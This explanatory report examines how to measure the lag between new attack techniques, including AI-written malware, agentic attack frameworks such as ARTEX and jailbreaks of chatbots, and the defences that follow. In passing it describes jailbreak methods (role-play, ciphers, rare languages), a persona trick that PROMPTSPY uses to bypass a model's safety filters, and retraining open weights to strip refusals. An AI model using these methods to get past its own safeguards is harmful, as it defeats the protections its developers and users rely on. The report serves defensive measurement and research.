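# The lag between AI attack techniques and the defences built against them

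## What is being timed, and who needs the answer

In computer security, the lag between attack and defence is the time from the appearance of a new attack technique until a protection against it is in place. Antivirus companies have dealt with this lag for decades. AI complicates it because attackers now use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write and run their attacks, and because AI systems have themselves become targets, with safeguards that their makers update quite differently from an antivirus program. A figure for the lag therefore means little unless the reader knows what was new about the attack, which defence was needed and whose computers it had to reach.

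### Techniques, flaws and files

Suppose an accounts clerk opens an emailed invoice, and a program hidden inside it takes over the computer. Hiding a program in an invoice is an attack technique, a method that works with any number of invoices and clerks. The bug that let the program run without a warning is a flaw specific to the clerk's spreadsheet software. The invoice is a malicious file, which the attacker can swap for a slightly different one in seconds.

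Security teams mostly take their vocabulary for this from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a technique as "how" an attacker reaches a goal, for example by extracting stored login details from a computer. The goal is the tactic, and one attacker's particular way of extracting the details is a procedure. MITRE revises the catalogue twice a year and compiles it from public reports, so it omits techniques that their inventors keep secret.

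The software maker patches the flaw, and the antivirus company blocks the file. Neither step addresses the technique, because an attacker can still send another clerk a new invoice that exploits a different bug. Coverage of the technique means that a company's tool stops or flags the technique itself, including simple variants. A company that blocks a new file within the hour may still be far from that.

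### Attacks that use AI, and attacks on AI

The mildest use of AI in an attack is to have a model write the code. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June 2026 break-in in which the only new element was an AI-written script that listed the organisation's users and computers. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials and took the data out through ordinary cloud tools.

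Other malware calls a language model while it runs. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) dates the earliest known example, LAMEHUG, to July 2025. A later one, CLOSEDQUORUM, has several commercial models vote on its next step from a fixed menu, such as stealing data or making itself permanent on the machine, and then carries out the winning option. Agentic attack frameworks go further by letting models plan an intrusion and operate the tools for it with little human direction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China used two of these frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform.

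McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 AI-related samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks and found only 12 of them on customers' protected computers. Existing tools that monitor behaviour caught those 12, because AI had changed how the code was written but left its actions much the same. The company could count only what its own products detected, so the finding is weak evidence that nothing got past them. It is better evidence that a new way of producing malware need not be a new technique for defenders.

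In attacks on AI, the model is the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify or misbehave. Its examples include stop signs that a vision system misreads as speed-limit signs. A jailbreak is an input that gets around the restrictions on a language model's output. Some jailbreaks, such as role-play, exploit conflicts between the model's tendency to follow instructions and its safety training. Others put a forbidden request into a form that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a little-used language. Attackers have many such forms to try if the model can read many more than its trainers thought to cover.

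The two groups overlap. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that Google's analysts studied, sends a model a request under a harmless persona to bypass its safety filters, then uses the answers to operate the victim's phone. Defenders can intervene both on the phone and in the model provider's service, and the lag can differ between them.

### The tools and how their makers update them

A **signature** is a stored pattern that a tool uses to recognise a known malicious file. New signatures are quicker to ship than program code because they are data. Microsoft may update the detection logic of its Defender products several times a day. The updates arrive through Windows Update, or a company's administrators can push them to its machines. But someone has to see a malicious file before it can have a signature. A script that a language model wrote for a single break-in matches no stored pattern, so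 SC Media recommends that defenders look at behaviour instead.

**Network rules** apply the same idea to traffic. They contain patterns of known attacks, or the addresses of servers attackers use to control infected machines, and they reach customers much as signatures do. Markovic explains that CLOSEDQUORUM makes the address lists less useful because it gets its decisions from commercial AI services and doesn't need a server run by the attacker. Blocking those services outright would also cut off their legitimate users.

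**Endpoint detection** software watches what programs on a computer do. A program that starts harvesting passwords is suspicious whatever its file looks like. These products have a sensor, which is code, and detection content, which tells the sensor what to look for. SecurityWeek describes this division at CrowdStrike, a large maker of such software. Sensor updates go through rigorous testing and customers choose which of their machines receive them, while "rapid response content" is not code.

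Defending against a new technique can require both a software update and a content update. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that in February 2024 the company released a sensor version able to detect new attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. Rules for particular attacks then followed as content. If the sensor cannot detect a behaviour, new content will not help, and the defence has to wait for the slower software update. Microsoft releases its software and driver updates monthly, after weeks of testing. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft began in late May 2026 to release endpoint-detection updates separately from the monthly Windows updates, which is gradually removing one source of delay.

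**Software patches** change an installed program, usually to remove a flaw. The maker writes the patch, but the customer does much of the remaining work. In its 2022 patching guide, NIST advises organisations to find out which of their machines a flaw affects, decide on a response, obtain the patch, check that it is genuine, test it, install it and confirm that it has taken effect, which may need a restart. Customers often have good reasons to wait. The machine may run something that can stop only at scheduled times, the patch may break other software, or, in regulated sectors, the manufacturer may have to repeat a certification first.

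**Safety training** teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. It does this by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so changing what the model refuses means training it again. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the expense of retraining as one reason why companies add a **safeguard classifier**, a separate and usually much smaller model that screens what goes into the main model and what comes out. Its makers can retrain it without changing the main model. At Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, staff used to take from days to a couple of weeks to find a new attack, sort it, label fresh examples, retrain the classifier and put it back into service. The automated system that Ming and colleagues tested there now does most of this in hours. Vassilev and colleagues warn, however, that a classifier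 can fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

**Adversarial training** is the main defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give wrong answers. Developers alter inputs as an attacker would and train the model to give the right answer anyway. This produces a new model that can be less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a developer may have reason to withhold it even when the defence works. If the old model runs inside cars or cameras, someone must also replace it there.

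The test suites that developers use to check their defences also go out of date. Ming and colleagues observe that few papers on new jailbreaks come with a test set and that the standard suites stay largely fixed. A classifier can score well on them and still miss an attack that appeared after the suites were released.

### Where the update has to go

A hosted chatbot runs on its developer's servers, so when the developer replaces the safeguard classifier, every user's next request passes through the new one, and users don't have to install anything. Other hosted software works the same way, which is why NIST lists moving to it as one way to make someone else responsible for patching.

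Endpoint software has to reach computers that belong to other people. CrowdStrike had some 29,000 customers in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. A central push of new content can still be very fast. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine content update to gather data on possible new attack techniques (CrowdStrike, 2024). An error in the update crashed Windows machines that received it. The fault hit 8.5 million devices in the 78 minutes before the exposure ended at 05:27, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. A staged release would have limited the damage, but it would also have delayed a good update for the machines that received it last. Customers make the same trade-off when they assign their machines to Microsoft's update channels,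 which set how soon each machine gets the monthly changes.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can publish a safer version later, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded, and a classifier on its own servers does not protect a model that runs elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues note that people who hold the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The lag therefore has no end date for downloaded copies. Attackers can also use an open model's internals to compute jailbreaks, some of which then work on closed, hosted models.

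### From first use to installed protection

Several stages separate an attacker's first private use of a technique from a working protection against it, and these stages are rather different for malware than for a hosted chatbot.

| Stage | New malware technique, endpoint detection | New jailbreak, hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use | An attacker tries the technique on a target | A user obtains a forbidden answer and keeps the method private |
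| Discovery | Analysts investigate a break-in, or a researcher publishes the method | Monitoring, in-house testers, a customer or a public forum brings it to light |
| Analysis | Analysts work out which behaviour stays the same from case to case | Staff work out what distinguishes the method from known ones |
| Building a defence | Engineers write detection content, and sensor code if necessary | Staff gather or generate labelled examples and retrain the classifier |
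| Testing | The maker checks for missed attacks, false alarms and crashes | The developer checks for missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests |
| Release | The maker sends the update to customers, at once or in stages | The developer replaces the classifier on its servers |
| Installation | Each machine receives the update and puts it into effect | Users do nothing |

Real cases do not always start at the first step. Academic researchers publish many jailbreaks and adversarial examples before any criminal has used them. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had found a previously unknown flaw in a system-administration tool, apparently with a model's help, and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google's analysts discovered the plan and privately told the tool's maker, which may have prevented the attack. When an existing product catches a new technique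 by its behaviour, as McBroom found with most AI-written malware, protection predates the attack.

Automation also helps unevenly along the chain. Sangfor's system takes over most of the work once staff have confirmed a failure and, for a new jailbreak, supplied a description and at least 30 examples. People still have to find the jailbreak, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new ones unreliable. A maker that speeds up everything after discovery can report an impressive cycle time while attackers go on using a method that nobody has noticed. (How long each stage takes is the subject of a later section.)

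### Who needs the number

A security team needs to know the lag to decide what to do while it waits for protection. NIST gives it four options: accept the risk, reduce it, pass part of it to someone else, or remove the vulnerable system. Accepting the risk for a night may be sensible if protection will arrive tomorrow, but if it is months away, the team may have to isolate the machines or switch off a feature that the business relies on. For this decision, the lag ends when the team's own machines are protected, so measuring it to the vendor's release date usually understates it.

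The lag affects where a model developer should spend effort. *Rapid Response* (2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and other institutions, contrasts hardening a model in advance with watching for new jailbreaks and blocking them after seeing a few examples. With the second strategy, some attacks will succeed at first. That seems reasonable when a day's misuse does limited harm, but much less so when a single answer could do lasting damage.

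The developer must also decide who gets a powerful model first. Cisco's *Shields up* recounts that in early 2026 leading companies began to restrict access to their most advanced models because of security risks. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, was among those given early access, and it revised its expectations of future attackers as a result. A head start is useful only if it is long enough for defenders to build defences and for their customers to install them.

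A regulator might use the measured lag to set deadlines for reporting an attack, fixing a flaw or installing the fix. A deadline for the maker does little if most of the delay is on the customer's side, and a deadline that leaves customers no time for testing risks failures like the one in July 2024. With open-weight models, the regulator has to decide before release, because no later order can recall the copies.

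## Choosing the dates and calculating the lag

The lag is the end date minus the start date. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak on 1 March and the chatbot's safeguard classifier first blocks it on 15 March, the lag is 14 days. Published figures disagree largely because the people who calculated them picked different dates. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) compares two charts of how soon attackers exploit newly published flaws. Both draw on largely the same flaws, but their means for 2026 differ because they take their dates from different sources. The mean is 5 days in the chart that uses a catalogue of exploited flaws and about 3 hours in the chart that uses the first public exploit code.

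### What each pair of dates measures

A victim would measure the lag from the first private use of a technique, since the danger begins then whether or not anyone notices. Usually only the attacker knows that date. The date of first publication is much easier to establish because papers, talks and code repositories are dated, and any defender could have started work from then. The date of the first observed attack depends on who was watching and with what equipment.

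The end date needs as much care, because it could be the date of the first rule, of first vendor coverage, or of most users being protected. The first rule is the first released pattern that matches some form of the technique. First vendor coverage usually comes later, because handling the simple variants too may take several more rules. "Most users protected" needs a stated share, such as 90% of machines, and outsiders can rarely date it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, leave installation out of their calculations because each organisation knows only when it installed its own fix.

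| Start | End | What the lag tells you |
|---|---|---|
| First private use | Most users protected | How long attackers could use the technique on ordinary victims |
| First publication | First rule | How fast the quickest defender reacts to public information |
| First publication | First vendor coverage | How long a customer waits for a product that also handles variants |
| First attack seen | First vendor coverage | Whether the product was ready for the attacks people noticed |
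| First vendor coverage | Most users protected | How much of the delay is installation |

A negative lag means the protection existed before the starting event, as with the AI-written malware in McBroom's study. The lag is also negative when the finder warns the maker privately and the maker ships a defence before publication. The same defence can have a negative lag from one start date and a positive lag from another. Moses (2026) reports on Amazon's security blog that the company's decoy sensors recorded an attempt to exploit a pair of flaws called PHP2Shell on 17 October 2026, four days before their public disclosure. A rule released two days before disclosure would have had a lag of minus two days from publication and plus two days from the first attack seen.

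Time-to-exploit, a common figure in industry reports, is the time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first use in attacks. A negative time-to-exploit means attackers used the flaw before it was disclosed, which is bad for defenders, whereas a negative lag is usually good for them.

Positive and negative values also need separate summaries. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, calculated the time from the first evidence of exploitation to the first evidence of a patch. The patch came later for 59 flaws, by a median of 7.6 days, and earlier for 307 flaws, by a median of 188 days. An average over all 366 would describe neither group. For another 89 flaws, they could not tell which came first because both dates fell on the same day and at least one had no time recorded. They treat such a gap as anything from minus one day to plus one day. *Does Frontier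 AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) resolves similar ties by counting a flaw as a zero-day, meaning one attacked before defenders had public notice, if it was first exploited on or before the publication date. Either rule is defensible, but a reader comparing two studies needs to know which one each used.

### Good orders and lucky ones

Sometimes an analyst knows only the order of events, and the order is informative too. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, model the life of a software flaw as six events:

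- the vendor learns of the flaw
- a fix is ready
- users have the fix in place
- the public learns of the flaw
- someone publishes an exploit, meaning a way to use the flaw
- attackers use it on real systems

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but most of these make no sense. A vendor has to know about a flaw before fixing it and has to finish the fix before anyone can install it, which leaves 120. The model also assumes that the vendor learns immediately of anything the public knows, and that a published exploit immediately makes the flaw public. That leaves 70, all of them listed in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*, a page from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure.)

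CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* sets out twelve preferences about which of two events should come first, such as a fix being in place before attacks begin. The best of the 70 possible histories satisfies all twelve and the worst satisfies none. One preference is for an exploit to be published before attacks rather than after them. CERT/CC reasons that attackers have a greater advantage while they alone hold the exploit. This preference concerns only the order of events, and CERT/CC takes no position there on whether anyone should publish exploits.

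Events can happen in a good order by luck, so the model includes a baseline without skill, in which every event that could come next is equally likely. In the best-protected case, users have the fix before the public hears of the flaw. This takes three steps, each of which has to happen before either the public learns of the flaw or an exploit appears. The vendor has to learn of the flaw, then the fix has to be ready, and then users have to install it. Each step has a one in three chance, which gives 1/27, or 3.7%, the figure in CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories*. A vendor knowing of a flaw before attacks begin is much less impressive, because chance alone would produce that order 75% of the time.

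The measure of skill is how much of the room above chance a vendor has filled:

skill = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

A score of 0 means no better than chance, 1 means success every time, and a negative score means worse than chance. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the model to Microsoft's flaws from 2017 to 2020. Microsoft had a patch ready before public awareness for 2,610 of 2,694 flaws, or 97%, compared with 11% expected by chance, which gives a skill score of about 0.96.

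The model doesn't measure how long anything took, as CERT/CC acknowledges. A fix that arrives an hour after the first attack fails the test just as one that arrives a year after it does. The model also describes a single flaw with a vendor who can remove it. An attack technique usually has many vendors defending against it, so anyone applying the model to techniques should work out a separate history for each product.

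### Detection rules against recorded attacks

In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) used real attack traffic to date these events. They ran about 300 decoy servers at a time in Amazon's cloud. Each server accepted connections and recorded the incoming data but sent no reply. After about ten minutes it shut down, and another replaced it at a new address. Between March 2021 and March 2023, the servers collected 3 terabytes of traffic at 5 million addresses.

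The researchers then ran Cisco's detection rules for Snort, a program that inspects network traffic, over the whole archive, so a rule released in June could pick out an attack recorded in April. They inspected matching traffic recorded before a rule's release and discarded flaws whose rules also matched unrelated traffic, such as password guessing. This left 63 flaws and about 146,000 attack events.

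The study used the release date of the detection rule as the date of the fix, because it lacked good dates for software patches. The same date counts as both "fix ready" and "fix in place", on the assumption that customers install new rules at once. This assumption is generous, since non-commercial users of Snort received the rules 30 days late.

| Order of events | Observed | By chance | Skill |
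|---|---|---|---|
| Public aware before first attack | 90% | 67% | 0.71 |
| Rule in place before public exploit | 74% | 17% | 0.69 |
| Vendor aware before first attack | 90% | 75% | 0.62 |
| Rule in place before first attack | 56% | 19% | 0.46 |
| Rule in place before public awareness | 13% | 4% | 0.10 |
| Public exploit before first attack | 39% | 50% | −0.21 |

Across all nine orders that they could test, the mean skill was 0.37. The fourth row matters most here: for 44% of the flaws, the rule was not in place before the first recorded attack. Many of these rules missed by only a few days, and many came out within ten days of the flaw's publication. Just eight flaws had a rule before publication, and an affiliate of the rule maker had discovered five of those. Pauley and colleagues infer that the people who write detection rules usually hear of a flaw when everybody else does. If every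 rule that came within 30 days of publication had come out on publication day instead, they calculate, 65% of the flaws would have had a rule before the first attack. (They start that calculation from 54%, and elsewhere give 52%, for the share shown as 56% in the table. The discrepancy is too small to change the picture.)

Protection looks much better when we count attacks instead of flaws, because about 95% of the attack events came after the release of a matching rule. Attackers keep trying a flaw for months or years, so most attacks come late, but a single early one makes the flaw fail the first test. A company that mainly faces routine internet-wide scanning can reasonably use the 95% figure, but the 56% figure is more relevant to one that skilled attackers target early, especially since half of the unprotected attack events fell in the first 30 days after publication.

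The researchers used Cisco's rules to find the attacks, so the sample of 63 flaws excludes any for which Cisco never wrote a rule. This affects any estimate of the lag.

### Techniques that still have no protection

Leaving out techniques that are still uncovered makes the lag look shorter than it is. Suppose an analyst follows ten techniques for 180 days after publication. Six are covered after 2, 5, 9, 20, 40 and 90 days, and four are still uncovered on day 180. The median lag of the covered six is 14.5 days. The other four lags are unknown, but each is longer than 180 days, so they rank last when all ten are included. The median of all ten is 65 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth lags, which is about four and a half times as long.

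The mean is harder to estimate because four of the ten cases are still open. It is about 28 days for the six covered cases. Counting each open case as 180 days gives a minimum of 89 days for all ten.

Statisticians handle unfinished cases with survival analysis, which is used in medicine for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The analyst tracks the share of techniques that remain uncovered over time. In the example, the share starts at 100%, drops to 90% on day 2, and falls another ten points with each new defence. It reaches 50% on day 40 and stays there until day 90, when it drops to 40%. The median lag is the time it takes for half the techniques to be covered, so the data can only place it somewhere between 40 and 90 days.

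The method is most useful when the analyst has followed some techniques for longer than others. Suppose one of the four uncovered techniques came out only 30 days before the study ended. It tells us something about the first 30 days and nothing about day 40. The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, updates the share each time a technique gets coverage:

new share = old share × (1 − number covered that day / number still uncovered and under observation)

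After day 20 the share is 60%, with six techniques left. The recent one drops out at day 30, leaving five. One of these gets coverage on day 40, so the share falls to 60% × 4/5, or 48%. The estimated median is now 40 days. Deleting the recent technique would also have discarded its 30 days without coverage.

The lag estimate assumes that techniques leave the study for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to stop. If a team stops tracking the ones that nobody can block, the estimate will be too short.

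A defence may also exist without a recorded date. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated patch evidence for only 590 of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They leave the interval open for the other 3,168, but warn that patches for these may exist without a dated record. Of the 3,168, 821 had an undated web reference labelled as a patch. Recording all 3,168 as unprotected would make the lag look too long.

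A fixed window is a simpler alternative that works well for events that may never happen. In the example, four out of ten techniques had coverage within 30 days and six within 90. Householder, Spring and colleagues (2020) found that 4.1% of catalogued flaws had public exploit code within 365 days. A median over all flaws would have been meaningless because the great majority had no public exploit code.

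### Dating ARTEX

ARTEX, an agentic attack framework, shows how much of the lag can be calculated from public dates. An operator gives it a target and a goal, a planning agent divides the goal into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026) reports that the FBI dates the misuse to "at least August 2026". Amazon's decoy sensors captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November.

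Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) responded with guidance on 30 October, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) followed with an analysis on 5 November, and Cisco Talos published its own analysis on 13 November. The FBI notice was probably issued on 13 November too, because Eswar (2026), in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks*, covered it on 14 November and gave its number as FLASH-20261113-001. gHale's article on the notice did not appear until 17 November, so using that date would add four days of press delay to the lag.

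With only a month for the release and for the first known misuse, the lag is a range:

| Response | From release (July) | From known misuse (August) | From Amazon's first capture (3 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google guidance, 30 October | 91–121 days | 60–90 days | 27 days |
| Check Point analysis, 5 November | 97–127 days | 66–96 days | 33 days |
| Cisco Talos analysis and FBI notice, 13 November | 105–135 days | 74–104 days | 41 days |

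Defenders took between four weeks and four and a half months to respond publicly, depending on which pair of dates is used. The lags in the August column could be longer, because "at least August" allows for earlier misuse. Attackers made use of this time. By early November, Check Point had identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly reachable.

These end dates all mark the publication of advice and analysis that somebody then has to act on, not the release of a detection rule or the start of coverage. Cisco Talos filed its analysis under its antivirus and network intrusion prevention products, which suggests protection by 13 November, but the label doesn't show when a rule was released or what it catches. The lag from ARTEX's release to the first detection rule should therefore stay blank until someone finds a dated rule. The release history of a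 public rule set, the kind of record Pauley and colleagues used for Snort, is the place to look. Any matching rule would still need to be tested against ARTEX traffic.

Some protection may predate ARTEX, so the lag could be negative for some parts of an attack. ARTEX's agents use familiar tools such as the network scanner nmap, and according to the FBI notice, its traffic is noisy enough to trigger alerts. Alerts may not help much, though, because some intrusions described in the notice went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A company whose staff read alerts the next morning would detect such an intrusion too late to prevent it.

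### Where the dates go wrong

The most common error is to treat the first observed attack as the first attack. Any earlier use that was missed makes the measured lag too short. Of the 63 flaws in the Wayback Machine study, 44 also appeared in the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws. The decoy servers had recorded attacks on 26 of these before the catalogue listed them, and Pauley and colleagues report that the gap was more than 30 days in half of the cases. The servers recorded only attacks sent to Amazon's cloud, so they could also have missed earlier ones. A careful analyst therefore marks such a start date "no later than".

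Catalogues also often list old cases in bulk, so the listing date may be later than the first attack. The US catalogue, for example, listed 287 flaws on its first day, 3 November 2021. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 1,041 of their 3,756 exploitation dates fell on days when somebody had listed or imported a batch, and they excluded those dates when calculating intervals. An earlier version of their data had a worse fault. One collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and these records made up 40% of the exploitation dates. Correcting the mistake cut the median delay for late patches from 39.5 days to 10.6. They could trace it only because they had kept the source of every date.

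The end date should be when a product catches simple variants of an attack, but analysts often use the date of the first rule. With Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software, attackers could disguise the malicious text so that it slipped past a simple rule and turned back into an attack inside the victim's software. Their disguises grew more sophisticated over the following days, and Cisco released several groups of rules in response. The first rule's date therefore gives the lag only for the crudest version of the attack. To date coverage, a tester has to choose a set of simple variants beforehand and record when the product first catches them all.

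Vendors also measure their own performance, and they have products to sell. A security company typically chooses which attacks to count, decides what qualifies as a detection and announces the date. Its telemetry also omits whatever its product missed. Outsiders can seldom check the intermediate steps either. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found no published date for when the vendor received or acknowledged the report for any of their 3,758 flaws. The retrospective method partly addresses these problems by having someone other than the vendor record the attacks, take each rule's release date from a public history, and run the old rules on the old traffic to see what they would have caught. This is much harder for a hosted chatbot because the developer can change a classifier without publishing the old version, so an outside tester has to try the same jailbreaks at regular intervals and keep the results.

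## Measuring the lag for malware

For malware, the easiest lag to measure is that of a single file. Most researchers use VirusTotal, an online service that runs each uploaded file through about 70 antivirus engines (the scanning parts of antivirus products) and shows which ones flag it as malicious. The analyst notes the date of the first upload, has the service rescan the file daily, and records when a given engine first flags it. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) describes a large-scale comparison of this kind, which pairs VirusTotal's results with the submission dates of 635,000 samples from MalwareBazaar, a site where security staff share malware.

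### Dating a single file

The date a file was uploaded to a service such as VirusTotal shows only that the file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, report that their employer, CrowdStrike, knows of samples that existed for months or years without reaching any such service. They know of no study of how long a new file takes to reach a computer where a security company could see it. Earlier work they cite found that an antivirus company may see a sample 100 days before VirusTotal does. A lag counted from the first upload is therefore likely to be too short, by an unknown amount.

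The software that builds a Windows program also writes a date into the file. Attackers can falsify this date, and some ordinary build tools replace it with an arbitrary value. Raff and Kapoor compared it with the upload date for 2.9 million files and found large differences about as often in harmless programs as in malicious ones. They also trained models to estimate the upload date from a file's contents, but the errors spanned a substantial part of the 64 weeks over which the files had been collected. An analyst who has no record of anyone seeing the file can't recover the date from the file itself.

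The end date is also hard to determine, because engines change their verdicts. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), followed 14,423 Windows files that first reached VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. They had 65 engines scan every file daily for 396 days, apart from 18 days lost to technical problems. The verdicts changed about 2.6 million times, and more than half of these changes were part of brief glitches, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day.

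These glitches can ruin a lag estimate by making late detection look more common than it is. About half of the files had no detections on the first day. At least one engine flagged 81% of those files at some point over the following year, but the share falls to about 27% once the glitches are removed. Requiring two engines to agree also helps. Under that rule, the overall verdict changed during the year for only 3% of all the files, compared with 42% when a single engine was enough. A sensible end date for the lag is therefore the first day of a lasting verdict from at least two engines.

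Those two engines should also be independent. Zhu and colleagues found six engines whose verdicts matched almost day for day on 98% of the files, so six new detections on one morning may come from a single discovery. An engine can also flag malware early without recognising it. The researchers disguised known ransomware with commercial tools that scramble a program's code, then did the same to two harmless programs, one of them a text editor. About three quarters of the engines flagged some of the harmless files. An engine that flags everything disguised this way has a lag of zero for the ransomware, even though it has recognised only the disguise.

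VirusTotal's engines also differ from the products that people install. Zhu and colleagues tested the desktop versions of 36 engines and found that each disagreed with its VirusTotal version on some files. The date on VirusTotal is a reasonable estimate of when a vendor knew about a file, but a poor estimate of when a particular customer was protected.

### The 48-day figure

The best-known figure for antivirus delay is 48 days. It comes from *CloudAV* (2008), in which Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian wanted to show that running several antivirus engines on a central server would protect computers better than running one on each machine. They had 7,220 malware samples that decoy machines, spam traps and similar tools had collected between November 2006 and November 2007. They updated ten engines the day after collection ended, then stopped updating them and checked how many samples of each age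 the engines recognised.

| Samples collected within the last | One engine (average) | Ten engines together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 73.9% | 96.7% |
| Month | 63.1% | 95.0% |
| Week | 59.6% | 94.4% |

On average, an engine missed about four in ten samples from the most recent week. Kaspersky's engine recognised 78.5% of that week's samples, while Avast's recognised 39.6%. The ten engines together recognised 94.4%, so most of the samples that one vendor missed were already known to another. Much of the delay in 2007 was therefore the time knowledge took to spread between vendors.

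The 48-day figure comes from a separate test of one engine, McAfee's. Oberheide and colleagues searched a year of its weekly signature files for the first one that recognised each sample. The average delay was about 48 days for the 5,147 samples that a signature update eventually caught. The average excludes the other 2,073 samples (29%), so it is too short, for the reason given in the previous section. Using weekly files lengthens the average, but only by a few days, because a signature released on a Tuesday might not appear in the archive until the weekend.

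The missing samples matter even more for the median. Half of the 7,220 samples is 3,610, which is 70% of the number McAfee caught. The median lag for the whole set is therefore roughly the time McAfee took to make 70% of its eventual detections, which must be longer than the median for the detected samples alone. This estimate is rough because samples collected in the last few weeks had little time to be caught. A survival analysis would account for that.

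The 48-day figure comes from one product in 2007 and covers only the files it eventually recognised. Companies then shipped signatures as files that customers downloaded, whereas Microsoft now updates its detection logic several times a day. The figure does not measure the current lag because it comes from a different kind of product.

### Traces before the sample

The 48 days begin only once a collector has the sample. In *A Lustrum of Malware Network Communication* (2017), Lever, Kotzias and colleagues looked for signs of what happens before that. They took 26.8 million samples from 2011 to 2015, each run for up to five minutes in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing malware. They listed the internet domains the samples contacted, removed the harmless ones as well as they could, and searched for the rest in the records of a large US internet provider, which showed when its customers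 had first looked up each domain.

About 327,000 domains remained after filtering, and 302,953 of them had been active at least two weeks before anyone analysed the corresponding sample. The average gap was 192 days for domains linked to unwanted programs, such as aggressive advertising software, and 623 days for those linked to established malware families.

The 623 days are best treated as a generous upper limit on the time before discovery. The provider's records show only that somebody looked up the domain, and the malware may not have existed yet. Lever and colleagues suggest that attackers may register a domain and point it at something harmless for months to build a good reputation. Some malware also uses legitimate hosting services that were active long before the malware appeared. An expired domain may have had an innocent previous owner, although many long gaps remained after a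 check against expiry dates. Even if only a small part of each gap was malicious activity, the wait for somebody to find the sample could easily have been longer than the wait for a signature.

The study also measured how quickly domains were added to public blacklists, which network equipment uses to block them. Only 30% of the entries appeared before the sandboxes had recorded the domain, and 20% appeared more than 500 days afterwards. In those late cases, somebody already had the evidence, and the delay was in passing it on.

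### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer data show that late detection persists, but they don't give a figure to replace the 48 days. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. No engine initially flagged 6,315 of the malicious files, but when VirusTotal scanned them again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. Each file therefore had a positive lag for every engine on the service, including those from the largest companies.

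The re-scan happened too late to tell whether the first detection came on day 2 or day 29. The data also can't be used to estimate how common initially undetected files are, because Joyce and colleagues limited ordinary malware to a fixed number of files per week but collected as many of the initially undetected ones as they could. They do describe such cases as rare.

Coverage also varies widely between malware families, which are groups of related malicious programs. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware drawn from expert reports, compares how many VirusTotal engines flag each sample. More than 42 engines flagged even the hardest samples of a family called Cookiethief, while no engine flagged some samples of Gigabud. Each sample has only one scan result, so the comparison measures coverage at one moment, not how long that coverage took to develop. Still, the variation shows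 why an average lag for all malware can mislead a bank worried about one family.

### From a file to a technique

A technique takes longer to cover than a file because the product must also catch variants the vendor has never seen. Suppose attackers use a new way of hiding a program inside a document, and a tester prepares five simple variants. The product catches them 0, 2, 3, 9 and 40 days after publication. The median lag per file is three days, but the product covers the technique only from day 40, because an attacker could have used the last variant until then.

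The tester also has to keep the variants away from the vendor. If the vendor receives all five, it can write five signatures, and the product will pass without detecting the technique itself. One solution, suggested by Oberheide and colleagues' frozen engines, is to save a copy of the product each week and later run every copy against variants made after that week. The date of the earliest copy that catches them all is the date of coverage. Many current products do part of their work on the vendor's servers, which a saved copy can't reproduce, so the tester has to keep running fresh variants against those products over the weeks.

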